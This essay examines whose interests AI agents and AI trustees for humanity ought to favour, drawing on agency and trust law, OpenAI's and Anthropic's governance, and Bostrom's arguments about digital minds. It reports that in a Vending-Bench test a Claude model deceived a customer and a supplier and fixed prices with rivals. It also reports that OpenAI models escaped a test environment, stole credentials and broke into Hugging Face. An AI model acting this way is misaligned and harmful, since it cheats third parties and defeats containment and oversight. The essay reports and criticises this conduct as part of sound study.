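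Under its constitution, Claude should behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes "Not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf". In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

This is stricter than the law in at least one respect. Suppose Claude is buying a used car for a woman who will pay up to 6,000 dollars, and the seller asks whether she can go above 5,000. The professional rules for American lawyers ordinarily let a lawyer claim that 5,000 is his client's limit, because they do not count a party's bargaining position as a material fact. The constitution says that Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, so it may keep her limit secret but may not misstate it. She might pay a few hundred dollars more as a result. That seems fair if she knows about the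 rule when she chooses the system, just as a client might knowingly hire a scrupulous agent.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give authority over its models first to the company, then to developers, then to users. One of the Spec's general aims is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", and it forbids models to take illegal actions. The aim also covers some lawful harms, but only serious ones, so it probably wouldn't protect the bookseller who loses a little on every sale.

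Both documents permit a model to favour the person it works for, within limits, rather than weigh everyone's interests equally. Agency law does the same, and the documents differ from it mainly in how much they protect outsiders.

### Deceiving customers for profit

A model might not follow a written rule. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with 500 dollars and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and answers complaints, and is scored on its final bank balance.

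In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a test in which it told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model finished with about 8,000 dollars on average, more than any earlier model. It also promised a customer a refund but did not send it, and falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version with several competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices.

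Instructions would not excuse a human manager who fixed prices, which is a crime in many countries. The constitution would forbid it too. The model probably gave too much weight to the goal in its instructions, as a henchman would.

The customers did not exist, however, and the model may have treated the exercise as a game in which bluffing a supplier was acceptable, so the result is weak evidence about how often the same model would cheat a real customer. But a developer cannot safely rely on a model to tell a simulated shop from a real one, since a real shop that deals with its customers by email may look much the same to it.

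AI agents have already harmed outsiders. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a closed test environment, stole credentials and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Loyalty to OpenAI does not explain the break-in, because nobody there wanted it. A rule about what an agent may do for its principal would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI also needed to keep its agents contained.

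### How models weigh lives by nationality

A model might also favour some outsiders over others. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, a scale on which outcomes chosen more often score higher. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they calculated that saving one Japanese person was worth about as much as saving ten Americans.

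If GPT-4o does favour Japanese people over Americans, it has a partiality that nobody gave it. A Japanese consul may put Japanese citizens first because that is her job, but GPT-4o does not work for Japan. We might expect the opposite partiality from an American company that favoured its compatriots.

The ratio of ten to one depends heavily on the method, though. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving *N* people from a country is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number saved matters to the model and *b* measures how much it favours that country. Suppose that *a* is the same for both countries and that *b* is higher for Japan by 0.23. The model then values saving one Japanese person as much as saving e^(0.23/*a*) Americans, which is about 1.3 if *a* is 1 and about ten if *a* is 0.1. So a model whose choices hardly respond to the number of people saved can appear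 to value Japanese lives ten times as much, even if it favours Japan only slightly.

A direct test would be to ask the model many times, in different words, whether to save ten Americans or one Japanese person. If it nearly always chose the ten, the ratio would reflect the formula more than the model's preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025) that small changes in how researchers present questions can greatly change the cultural preferences that models seem to have. A model that must pick one of two answers also cannot show indifference, so an arbitrary habit may decide its choice.

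The finding still gives developers a reason to check their models for bias, because a slight bias that made no difference in one conversation could affect many people if a charity used the model to rank a million requests for help.

### AI that works for one state

A government agency may have good reasons to use an AI system that puts its citizens first. A system that processes Portuguese pensions should not send the money to Mozambique, just as a Portuguese clerk should not. The danger is that such a system would also do things a clerk would refuse to do.

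*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government gives AI agents public power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when it instructs them not to. *Law-Following AI*, a longer article they wrote with others, explains why the need is greatest in government. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of being sued restrains them less. Rulers have also depended on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an unlawful order, and a government could replace these people with AI agents that would obey it. The article therefore calls for government AI agents to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

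An AI agent that scrupulously followed American law would favour Americans over foreigners, because the law does. In 2020 the American Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. In 2008 Congress let the intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person, but did not let them target Americans in this way. The agent would therefore refuse to search an American's messages without a warrant, but would search those of a Mozambican in Mozambique when told to.

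Adding foreign law to the list would be complicated. Spies often break the law of the country they spy on while obeying their own, so an agent that had to follow every country's law could hardly spy at all, and few governments would accept that. International law is a more promising addition, since states have already agreed to much of it, and it forbids torture and attacks on civilians, whatever the victims' nationality. *Law-Following AI* notes that agents could violate international law but leaves open whether they should have to follow it, which may be the most important question for foreigners about which laws belong on the list.

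Even then, some harm to foreigners would be lawful, and the number of officials willing to carry it out has limited it in practice. If an analyst needs an hour to go through one person's messages, an agency with 1,000 analysts who each work 1,600 hours a year can examine at most 1.6 million people a year. An agency with AI agents might examine everyone in a foreign country. The same law might apply in both cases, but legislators who wrote it with analysts in mind never had to decide whether their government should be free to watch a whole population abroad.

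## Humanity as a beneficiary: who is included and who can enforce the duty

An AI developer could try to avoid favouring one person, company or state by serving everybody. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 Charter, where it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need a great deal of money, but promised always to try to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise "broad benefit". It also promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

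The word "primary" allows for other duties, such as duties to investors, as long as the duty to humanity comes first when they conflict. The Charter doesn't name anyone who may complain if another duty is put first.

### The restructuring of 2025

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the founders had thought a public charity would serve the mission best. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and later moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees there. OpenAI capped investors' profits, but at more than 250 billion dollars.

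In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against stockholders' profits. The nonprofit still controls it (Fortune, 2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change in court but agreed not to in return for conditions.

According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, only OpenAI's nonprofit may appoint and remove the company's directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a product. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*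 (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

Without that last condition, the same people could sit on both boards and supervise themselves. Even with it, a critic named Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. An unused power may still restrain people, but the public cannot easily tell whether it does.

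Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, asks whether OpenAI can save both humanity and its shareholders. The conditions give a clear order of priority on safety, but they seem to leave the directors more freedom over prices, or over which countries get a product first.

The wording of the promise has become weaker. Gioino (2026) reports that the restructured company's mission statement no longer mentions safety. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the principles OpenAI issued that April omit the sentence about fiduciary duty, according to Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain thinks the Charter's commitments survived the restructuring, but that the nonprofit lost the right to govern any AGI OpenAI develops.

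### Who can go to court

An ordinary private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify. If a woman leaves money in trust for her nephews, any of them can sue a trustee who spends it on himself. A private trust for humanity would normally fail, because no court could say who was entitled to what. A charitable trust can benefit the public without identifying individuals, but members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce it.

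Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case against OpenAI, set out California's rules on charitable trusts in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. A charitable trust requires someone who intends to create it, property, and a charitable purpose. The purpose can be as broad as advancing knowledge, but a gift to a charity for its general purposes creates no trust, while a gift for medical research does. The Charter's sentence about humanity sets aside no property, so it creates no trust by itself.

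Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The courts have since let trustees, donors and others with a special interest sue, while trying to protect charities from harassment by the general public. In a 2005 case, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, but the university did not hire a qualified person. The court let the donor sue. A patient whom the research might have helped presumably could not have sued.

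Musk gave OpenAI about 38 million dollars and sued as a donor, claiming he had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. The next month, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), California's attorney general refused to make Musk a relator, a private person who sues with the state's authority. In January 2026 the judge ruled that Musk could still go to trial as a donor.

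Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May 2026 nine advisory jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict form told jurors to stop once they found a claim late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

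Musk has said he will appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese commentary on the case, reports that he asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so he could appeal immediately, but that the court had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending, and in July the judge appointed a mediator, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

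No court has decided whether the promise to benefit humanity binds OpenAI. A victory for Musk would not have decided it either, because he was suing to enforce a donor's conditions. If publishing a powerful model's code helped criminals build weapons, keeping the code open would honour his condition but might harm nearly everyone.

That leaves the attorneys general to enforce the duty. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* calls the public the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "including the people of California and Delaware". Voters in those two states elect the attorneys general, and the states together have about 40 million inhabitants, or half of one per cent of humanity. Suppose OpenAI agreed to a deal that brought many jobs to California but did serious damage in Malawi. An attorney general who opposed the deal would annoy many of her voters, and the Malawians she was trying to protect could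 not vote for her.

People outside the company can't rely on its legal form instead. Under Delaware's statute, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to make directors weigh that benefit properly.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it added a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. This is a purpose trust, whose trustees must pursue a stated purpose and which needs no beneficiaries. Its purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

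The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and the number they elect is designed to rise in stages to a majority of the board. They do not run the company themselves, and their main power is to choose the people who do. They also choose their own successors.

This design deals with conflicts of interest more directly than OpenAI's, since a trustee who owns no shares gains nothing when they rise. It does less about enforcement. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the trust agreement lets the company and certain groups of stockholders enforce it. If the trustees approved a reckless director, the people he endangered could complain only to the trustees and the investors.

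### No favourites among beneficiaries

A trustee with several beneficiaries must be impartial between them, so the court in Brown's hotel case refused to let one beneficiary take a controlling block of shares.

Impartiality can allow unequal shares. Suppose a man leaves £1 million in trust, with the income going to his widow for life and the capital to his children after her death. Bonds that pay 6 per cent would give the widow £60,000 a year, but if prices rise by 3 per cent a year and she lives for 20 years, the children's capital will buy only what about £550,000 buys now. Company shares that paid 3 per cent and kept up with prices would give her £30,000 a year and preserve the capital's buying power. The trustee may choose something in between, and may take account of her needs, but he may not ignore the children because he prefers her.

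Portugal may favour its citizens over Malawians, within limits, because Malawians are outsiders to its government. A trustee for humanity cannot favour Portuguese people on that ground, because Malawians are also its beneficiaries. Even if the trustee may put human beings ahead of everything else, that does not permit it to put some human beings ahead of others.

Suppose a company with a duty to humanity has a medical system that can examine 10 million people this year. The system would find 10,000 cancers that doctors would otherwise miss if used at home, and 100,000 if used in poorer countries. A health minister whose country owned the system could justifiably use it at home, at least if she had met her other duties to foreigners. To do the same, the company needs a reason that it could also give to patients abroad. It could say that their hospitals have no scanners, or that it needs sales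 at home to pay for use abroad, but not simply that it is an American company.

The US government might order an AI company to serve Americans first, and a trustee must obey the law. A company that can receive such orders should be careful about promising impartiality to everyone. The danger is greater if AI becomes very powerful. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider the extreme case in which one nation, organisation or individual ends up controlling everything. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would make this more likely than it is now, but they don't claim it is likely.

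### People who do not exist yet

Private trusts often provide for unborn grandchildren, and charities may last for centuries, so the law readily accepts future beneficiaries. Humanity's trustee would still face the difficult question of how much future people should count.

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish between developing superintelligence safely at some time and developing it soon enough to benefit people now alive. Suppose it would prevent 50 million deaths a year from illness and old age, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk of its killing everyone from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. During those ten years, 500 million people would die whom it could have saved. The lower risk would save 3 per cent of 8 billion lives in expectation, or 240 million. The trustee should therefore not wait if it counts only people now alive, but it should wait if it counts everyone who might live later,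 because extinction would prevent all of those lives too.

Simply adding up present and future people, though, would leave the living with almost no protection. Bostrom and colleagues note that the reachable universe might support about 10^35 human lives. A one in 10^20 chance of securing that future would then be worth 10^15 lives, far more than the 8 billion people alive today. A trustee that reasoned this way could sacrifice everyone now alive for that chance.

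Trust law suggests a more sensible approach. The widow keeps a fair income whether her husband had two grandchildren or 200, because the trustee must be fair to each group regardless of its size. The trustee must also keep the grandchildren's money safe, but has no duty to persuade anyone to have children. On this model, a trustee for humanity owes future people a decent inheritance if they come to exist, but wrongs no one by failing to bring about the largest possible population. The case for waiting would then depend more on what people now alive want, and many of them care whether humanity survives them.

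### People who want no part in it

A person can refuse a gift or give up her interest in a trust, but if an AI project might kill everyone, she still bears the risk even if she refuses its benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They argue that she should get a fair share of the benefits if things go well, since nobody can compensate her if they go badly.

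That seems right as a minimum, and it would cover at least everyone alive when the danger arises, but it is much less than consent. If a neighbour stored explosives in his cellar and sent you a cheque every month, you could still ask him to move them. A developer might reply that no large project could get everyone's agreement, and that we let people build airports that some of their neighbours oppose. But an airport's neighbours can vote in the country that permits it, and they don't all risk death.

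Other people will accept the arrangement but disagree about what it should achieve. One community may want to extend human life by centuries, while another believes this would be a grave wrong. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have one chance in ten of power over ten people's lives. A trustee could therefore often avoid choosing between communities by leaving each in control of its own affairs, though this would not help where two peoples claim the same city.

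### Judging for humanity or obeying it

A trustee uses its own judgement about what is good for the beneficiary, while an agent follows a principal's instructions. Suppose an AI system working for humanity could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. As a trustee, it may release a modified insect tomorrow because it expects to save those lives. If it is wrong about the effects on crops or other animals, the people who suffer will have had no chance to stop it. Colonial governments also claimed to know what was good for the people they ruled.

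If the system waits for instructions, somebody has to give them, and humanity has no procedure for doing so. The company that built the system could give them, but then the system is the company's agent, whatever the charter says. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but most voters live where there is little malaria, and they might reject the plan because of a small risk to themselves. A majority could also vote to harm a minority, and a system that refused to carry out that instruction would be using its own judgement again.

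A sensible arrangement for the mosquitoes would let the countries with malaria decide after hearing from their neighbours, and would start the release somewhere the system could reverse it. The system could advise and refuse clearly harmful orders. More people will die if the countries delay, but the case for accepting those deaths is stronger while nobody can check the system's judgement well.

People also need a way to end the arrangement if it goes badly. In English law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can agree to end it, even if the trustees object. Humanity could never do this, because it includes children and people not yet born. The power to dismiss its trustee would have to belong to a smaller group, such as a large majority of governments, and the trustee would have a reason to please that group first.

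## Whether an AI trustee for humanity may favour humans

An AI trustee for humanity would have to be impartial between its beneficiaries, who are all the world's people. But it would also affect beings it was not appointed to serve. If it drained a marsh to grow rice, for example, the herons that nest there would lose their home. Its position towards these beings resembles Portugal's towards Malawians, so it makes sense to ask whether the reasons that may let Portugal put its citizens first would also let the AI put humans first.

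### Permissibility as a goal

The answer matters for a proposal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), when considering what goal builders should give a superintelligent system. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that the system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The builders would not have to write down the right values themselves, and people's values could improve.

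Bostrom saw that these idealised wishes might still be bad ones. If the system consulted only the adults now alive and acted only where they broadly agreed, a selfish minority could block any protection for animals. So he considered adding a moral limit. The system would choose, from the actions morally permissible for it, one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. It would shut itself down if it found that there are no moral truths, or that its builders had acted wrongly in giving it this goal.

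Under this instruction, humanity's wishes cannot make an act permissible. The system will favour human beings whenever we would want it to, provided that doing so is permissible for it. What is permissible for the AI may differ from what is permissible for us, just as a father may save his own child first when a stranger may not.

Bostrom pointed out that the limit could be loose or very tight, depending on which moral theory is true. The system has plenty of room to do what we want if morality consists of a few basic prohibitions, but almost none if only the best available act is permissible. Suppose an act is right only if no other would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The system might then turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. That is unlikely to be human brains, so we would probably all die. Bostrom would rather set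 aside our galaxy for people and animals and let the system convert a hundred billion others. He admits that someone who prefers this does not always put moral permissibility first, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts this. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, which might hold 10^24 thriving beings or 10^45 even happier ones. He thinks choosing the smaller number would be a far greater wrong than any committed on Earth. He compares excusing it by pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he still shares Bostrom's preference.

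If the pleasure theory is true, Haggstrom is right. On most other views, his comparison with murder undermines his argument. A murder victim exists and loses her life, whereas the 10^45 beings do not exist yet, and the system would have to kill people to make room for them. If it is wrong to kill some beings to create others, the system would have to spare any inhabited galaxy, so sparing ours would not favour humans.

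Partiality would in any case protect people poorly against numbers like these. Even if each human counted a million times as much as one of the new beings, 10^24 people would count only as much as 10^30 of the new beings. A rule against killing people protects them here, and outsiders can claim that protection too. Partiality matters in less extreme cases, where people are safe and the question is how much more they may have.

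### Animals, digital minds and other civilisations

Bostrom and colleagues say that AI policy should aim at a future that achieves humanity's potential while being considerate to "beings of all kinds" whose interests our choices may affect. Many animals can plainly suffer, so they belong among these beings, but it is much less certain who else does.

Digital minds are computer programs with experiences or interests of their own, if any exist or ever will. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how to stop machines from harming people and other morally relevant beings, and whether machines could have moral status. If they could, the beings an AI trustee might harm would include other AI systems. Bostrom's website describes a later paper he wrote with Carl Shulman, "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", as the start of a search for a modus vivendi,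 or workable terms for living together, with AIs that have moral status and political rights.

These outsiders could quickly become numerous. The draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) tentatively suggests that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling about every year. If so, delaying superintelligence by a year could more than double the total time that digital minds will have lived before it arrives.

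The same draft is mostly about a third group, the "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists. It might consist of alien civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever is running the simulation if our world is one. If these beings have common norms, he thinks we have both moral and selfish reasons to respect them. Similarly, if everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it.

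Bostrom concludes that caring only about the welfare of human beings and other life on Earth "may be objectionable and unwise". But he does not ask us to give up every preference for ourselves. A good "cosmic citizen" might be allowed to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, although it would not be entitled to decide for itself how much.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what aliens and superintelligences would want. The post also suggests that it is hard to know whether anyone could test the idea. We cannot do much about norms that nobody has told us. Still, an AI that could travel to other stars should not assume that everything it finds there belongs to humanity.

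The four main arguments for favouring compatriots are about states, and Bostrom does not use them to interpret his proposal. The philosophers who made these arguments might not accept extending them to an AI.

### Protectors for everyone else

Goodin lets a state put its own citizens first only on the presumption that everybody else has an advocate too. That presumption is fairly safe for powerful alien civilisations, if any exist. If humanity's trustee and another civilisation's capable trustee both wanted to mine the same asteroid, each could bargain for its own side. But some civilisations could be defenceless, and the trustee could not assume that anybody else was bargaining for them.

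Animals have no government. Charities and officials speak for them, but these have little money or power, and the people in them belong to the species on the other side of most disputes. In his late lecture *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams observed that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves but animals never will, so "human beings will always act as their trustees". He was not arguing that animals have the legal rights of beneficiaries. But if people are trustees for animals in any serious sense, this limits what they can ask an AI to do, just as a guardian who may not spend a child's inheritance on himself may not hire someone else to spend it on him.

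Goodin also argues that dividing up the work gets more of it done, as it does for doctors who need an hour to learn each case. An AI that needed only a second per case would learn a hundred in under two minutes. It could also coordinate its actions so that they would not obstruct one another, as those of a crowd of rescuers would. Land, energy and money would still be scarce, but assigning the AI to one species would not produce more of them.

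The best reply is that an AI with the narrower job of serving people is easier to hold accountable. People can judge whether it is serving them and replace it if it is not. An AI that had to balance the interests of every creature could explain a failed harvest by citing the benefit to a trillion insects, and nobody could check the calculation.

People also need to know that a system much more capable than they are will not trade their lives for some larger good. An argument Williams made against utilitarians supports this. Utilitarians sometimes ask us to correct our biases by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams replied that if we really took in all the suffering in the world, even for a moment, and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. He thought we could not stay sane if we cared equally about all suffering. An AI might lack this limitation,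 and so might be able to act on the conclusion that the planet should be annihilated.

These are good reasons to forbid the AI to sacrifice people, and perhaps to appoint it to serve only them. But they don't justify leaving animals without a protector, because people could give that job to a second AI or a public office with the power to delay projects that threatened animals and challenge them in court. Goodin's bathers had to appoint a lifeguard to be free of the job themselves, and the same reasoning seems to apply here. Until such a protector exists, the trustee cannot dismiss harm to the herons as someone else's responsibility.

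A protector's independence would matter as much as its existence. If people could dismiss it whenever it became inconvenient, it would not be much of an improvement, just as a tenant gains little from a lawyer whom her landlord can sack.

### Loyalty to the species

Miller thinks that fellow nationals have special duties to one another because a nation is an ethical community, whose members are committed to each other. Humanity is at best a weak example of such a community. It has no common public culture of the kind he describes, and it rarely acts as one body, although the eradication of smallpox came close. Duties to human beings as such are also usually thought of as general duties, which special duties are supposed to add to. They look like special duties only to an outsider they do not cover, such as an intelligent alien.

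Williams offers a better argument for a community of this sort. Critics such as the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer call the preference for human beings "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams answers that someone who prefers human beings need not think they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Human beings matter more "to us", which he finds unsurprising.

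He also denies that the preference works like racism. When racists had to defend themselves, they falsely said that black people were less intelligent or less moral. They needed such a claim because "he's black" did not look like a reason, whereas "it's a human being" does. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what each of them can do. Singer would instead base our treatment of each creature on its own capacities, such as self-awareness.

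Williams imagines that kind and reasonable aliens arrive on Earth. They are better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate with them and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already rely on when we give special consideration to human beings. We seldom have to name it only because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

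*A Sensible Speciesism?*, an article that defends Williams, reports several objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. He thinks Williams understates how much favouring humans resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Miller's answer to Holtug, that an unchosen feature can still be relevant, would help Williams answer the objection about arbitrariness. But Williams would then have to show that the relationship between human beings is valuable, and the way we react to a fire is only some evidence of that.

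*Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence by a philosopher who disagreed with him about animals, makes a more damaging criticism, that loyalty to one's own kind cannot plausibly justify the range of harms to animals that Williams presumably wanted to defend. This seems right, because loyalty to the species at most allows people to help one another before they help animals. Williams thought that sympathy for animals was part of a humane outlook, so his view does not support people who feel none.

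It is harder to extend any of this to an AI. When Williams says that human beings matter more to us, "us" means human beings, and the AI is not one. An impartial AI that governed us well would look a lot like the aliens he imagines. Savulescu objects that Williams relies on internalism, the disputed view that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what he already cares about. On that view, an AI built to care about people would have a reason to favour them. But a company could give its AI a reason to favour its shareholders in the same way, and that would give outsiders no more cause to accept the favouritism.

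A better reply is that the AI does not need to be loyal itself. An executor who has never met a dead woman's children gives them her money, even if other children need it more, because she was free to leave it to them. Similarly, if people may put one another first, an AI may carry out their wishes with a permission derived from theirs. This is probably the best argument for a partial AI, because it does not depend on the AI feeling anything for us.

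The role of trustee also limits how far an AI may favour humans. An executor can give away only what the deceased owned, and humans may have no rightful claim to the planets of another star. Like the tax adviser with 300 clients, the AI must also consider the combined effect of its work. A gardener is perhaps entitled to spray her roses, even though this kills a few hundred insects. But an AI that sprayed a billion gardens in the same week could wipe out species across whole continents, which none of the gardeners had any right to do.

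### Outsiders who live under the AI's rules

Nagel and Blake think citizens owe one another equality because they live under the same coercive laws. An AI that only gave advice would coerce nobody, so their arguments would not apply to it. An AI that governed would decide where wolves may live and how farmers may keep hens. Digital minds would depend on it completely, since it could pause, copy or delete them. If sharing a coercive government creates a claim to equality, they might have this claim as much as humans do.

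Blake's argument rests on autonomy, so it probably does not cover a hen, which does not plan its life, but it would cover a digital mind that made plans. Nagel would instead ask whether the AI governed in the digital minds' name and expected them to uphold its laws. The AI could reply that it made the laws in humanity's name and that everyone else only had to obey. But the conqueror gave the people of his province the same excuse, and it is no better when an AI gives it.

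Neither argument gives a distant civilisation a claim to equality with us, because the AI does not govern that civilisation. That could change if the AI claimed a large part of the galaxy and kept others out by force. It would then be exercising power over them, much as a state does at its border, and would owe them at least a reason for excluding them.

The best argument for treating people differently from AIs is again security. A human population takes decades to double, but a program with access to enough computers might make a billion copies of itself over a weekend. If every copy had a vote, people would quickly lose any say in how they were governed. In his draft, Bostrom mentions a related problem between civilisations. Votes could go to each person, each civilisation or even each unit of computation, and he thinks we should not insist on whichever system appeals to us.

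People could therefore reasonably limit how often digital minds copy themselves and what power they have over elections and weapons. But these limits would not make a digital mind's suffering matter less. A government that quarantines a traveller because she may be infectious still owes her meals and a bed. The limits should also be open to challenge, because otherwise people would be judging their own case, as colonial trustees did.

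### Digital workers

Sangiovanni bases equality on a fair return among people who sustain the same institutions. If digital minds keep a country's accounts, run its trains and obey its laws, they seem to sustain its institutions just as the Brazilian worker in Lisbon does. But nobody owes a washing machine a fair return for being useful, because nothing can go well or badly for it. So whether digital minds are owed a fair return depends on whether they have interests, and their usefulness does not show that they do.

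If AIs do have interests, reciprocity is an awkward argument for favouring people. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to be able to do almost all human work. If machines did that work, an AI that favoured those who contributed most would favour the machines. Sangiovanni could protect people's claims by saying, as he does about poorer citizens, that obeying the law is contribution enough, but then every law-abiding digital worker would have a claim too.

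People designed the digital workers, paid for them and wrote the books they learned from. This is a fair reason to let the people who built them recover their costs, but it doesn't show that the workers owe everything to us. Parents also pay for a child's education and teach her to speak, and they do not gain a right to her wages for the rest of her life.

Competition between countries is another excuse for not protecting digital workers. Bostrom and colleagues warn that countries which protected these workers from exploitation could lose business to countries that did not, until the protections disappeared. If decent treatment added 10 per cent to the cost of running a digital accountant, a country that required it might drive its accountancy firms abroad. This gives one country some reason to hesitate, but more reason to seek an agreement with the others. A trustee for all humanity that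 was powerful enough to set the rule everywhere could not use this excuse, because no firm could escape the rule by moving.

### Three ways to share electricity

Suppose an AI trustee for humanity controls the output of some new power stations. Digital minds also exist, and everyone agrees that they have experiences. The trustee can choose between three plans. Plan A gives people all the new electricity and some of what the digital minds use now. Plan B gives people all the new electricity and leaves the digital minds with what they have. Plan C shares the new electricity between people and digital minds.

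The table shows how much each group's welfare would change from its current level, on a single scale. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the welfare of people and digital minds on one scale. The last three columns add the two groups' changes, counting those of digital minds fully, at half, or at a quarter.

| Plan | People | Digital minds | Total, counted fully | Total, counted at half | Total, counted at a quarter |
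| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | −40 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 110 | 80 | 65 |

An impartial trustee that wanted the best total would choose C. One that gave digital minds a quarter of the weight it gave people would choose A, which makes digital minds much worse off so that people can gain a little more. No weight makes B better than both other plans, because any weight low enough for B to beat C is also low enough for A to beat B. At a weight of exactly half, all three are equal.

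Choosing B therefore requires a separate rule against harming outsiders. Pogge and Miller defend such a rule for foreigners, and if it extends to digital minds, it forbids A no matter how much people would gain. The trustee may then prefer B to C only if a gain to a digital mind counts for less than half as much as the same gain to a person.

None of the four grounds shows that digital minds' welfare should count for less than half as much as people's. The figure of a half comes from the invented numbers, in which C takes 30 from people and gives digital minds 60. If C took only 5 from people, the weight would have to be below one twelfth to justify rejecting it. Cases where people lose so little may be common once people are rich. Bostrom thinks most of us would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have one chance in a hundred of getting a hundred galaxies, which suggests that people could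 give up a great deal without losing much they care about.

An impartial trustee might also put people first if it doubted that digital minds feel anything. Suppose there is only one chance in five that they do. C's gain to them is then worth 12 in expectation, which makes C's total 62, so the trustee would choose B over C. The doubt does not justify choosing A, even though A's expected total is now 92, because A might still harm beings that can feel. Similarly, a hunter may not fire into a bush if there is one chance in five that a child is behind it, however much he wants the deer.

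B is acceptable only if leaving the digital minds as they are doesn't wrong them. If people are forcing them to work in misery, B continues the harm, and the rule that excludes A also excludes B. The same is true of hens in overcrowded sheds.

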